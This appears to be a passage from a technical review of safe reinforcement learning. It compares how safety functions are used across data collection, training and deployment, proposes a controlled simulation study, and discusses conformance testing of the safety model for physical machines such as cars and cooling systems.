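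Other industrial projects have combined offline training with further learning on the machine. The survey of process engineering describes one controller that regulated the acidity of an algae reactor, learning first from a conventional controller's data and then from daily operation, and another that regulated temperatures in a distillation column. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

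The physical trials described earlier, of Kahn and colleagues' sidewalk robot and Huang and colleagues' robot arm, tested parts of the same problem. The sepsis results come from simulations, so they are not evidence about treating patients.

### Eight ways to use a safety function

The four earlier combinations of collection and training become eight if the safety function can also be off in deployment. "On" in training again means masked value updates. Published studies cover most of the combinations, but nearly every study uses a different task and a different safety function.

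| Collection | Training | Deployment | Closest published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | Most DSRL experiments (simulated) |
| Off | Off | On | V-OCBF's learned filter (simulated); Huang and colleagues' robot arm (physical, imitation only) |
| Off | On | Off | No clear example |
| Off | On | On | Galesloot and colleagues' shield (simulated); Cai and colleagues' guardian, with continued learning (simulated) |
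| On | Off | Off | Gadipudi and colleagues' robots (simulated) |
| On | Off | On | Cooling of commercial buildings (physical, retrained daily) |
| On | On | Off | Gadipudi and colleagues' robots after imitating the filter (simulated, without masked updates) |
| On | On | On | Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark (simulated, online learning only) |

The results in different rows are therefore hard to compare. If the cooling controller did better than a simulated robot, the reason could be the task, the safety function, the learning method or the data. Cai and colleagues' test on six video games isolated the effect of the value updates, but no offline study appears to have varied all three stages in this way.

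A sufficient study would use one task, one learning algorithm and one fixed safety function. The pendulum and quadrotor from Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark would be a good start, because it already uses a single precomputed safe set for replacement, projection and masking. The same behaviour policy should propose the actions in every log, and the logs should record both proposed and executed actions.

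Such a study is manageable in simulation. Researchers would collect data in four ways, without the safety function and with each of the three types of enforcement. Ten repeats of each would give 40 logs. Training on a small, a medium and a large part of each log, with and without masked updates, would produce 240 policies. Every policy would run without the function. Policies from unfiltered logs would also run with each type of enforcement, and policies from filtered logs would also run with the type used to collect their data, for a total of 600 tests. At 500 episodes per test, the study would need 300,000 simulated episodes.

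Each repeat needs a newly collected log. Training ten times on the same log would measure the variation due to randomness in training, but not the variation due to which actions the log happens to contain.

Four measurements matter for every test:

- Violations, as the share of episodes with at least one. With a sound function on in deployment, there should be none, and a single violation would reveal an error in the function or the software. With the function off, the figure shows how much of the constraint the policy has learned.
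- Return, compared with that of the behaviour policy behind the same safety function.
- The intervention rate in deployment, along with the size of the corrections.
- Coverage, measured by $C_\pi$ for the executed actions and by how often the policy reaches states with few logged examples.

Reporting all four measures would help explain failures. If return falls while coverage stays good, the cause is probably the learning algorithm or an overly restrictive safety function. If interventions rise and coverage is poor, the policy is probably extrapolating in states that follow a correction.

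The researchers should then repeat the main comparisons with a safety function whose model is deliberately wrong. For the car, they could weaken the real brakes, as in the earlier rain example, and leave the model unchanged. There is little direct evidence that better offline training still improves safety when the function is imperfect, and these comparisons would test that claim.

Only the two combinations with the function on in both collection and deployment are suitable for a dangerous physical machine. Logs already recorded from a trusted existing controller are an exception, since they may have been collected without the function. The cooling trial design by Luo and colleagues would work well for the physical stage. They alternated daily between the old and new controllers, left out the two hours after each change, and compared only hours with similar weather and demand.

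### Testing the model separately

Runs without violations while the safety function is on are weak evidence that its model conforms to the machine. A cautious policy may never come near the limits, so a wrong model would cause no harm during the test. Comparing each new state with the model's predicted set, as described for deployment, is a better test because it checks the model at every step, including those far from the limits.

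The bound for clean episodes applies here too if the test steps are independent. When 100,000 transitions all fall inside the predicted sets, the true share outside them is at most 0.003% with 95% confidence. At that rate, an episode of 1,000 steps could have a 3% chance of containing at least one transition outside its predicted set. Consecutive transitions are usually similar, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

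Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find the worst case. For the car, engineers would learn more from full braking on wet and icy roads, with worn brakes and a heavy load, at a safe distance from any wall. They should choose these conditions before seeing the results and keep the test data out of the data used to build the model. For conditions they cannot test, such as sudden brake failure, they need a physical argument or a separate backup.

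If the machine stays the same, these tests remain useful after engineers retrain the policy. Engineers would have to measure return and interventions again, but would need new conformance tests only if the new policy took the machine into conditions the earlier tests didn't cover.
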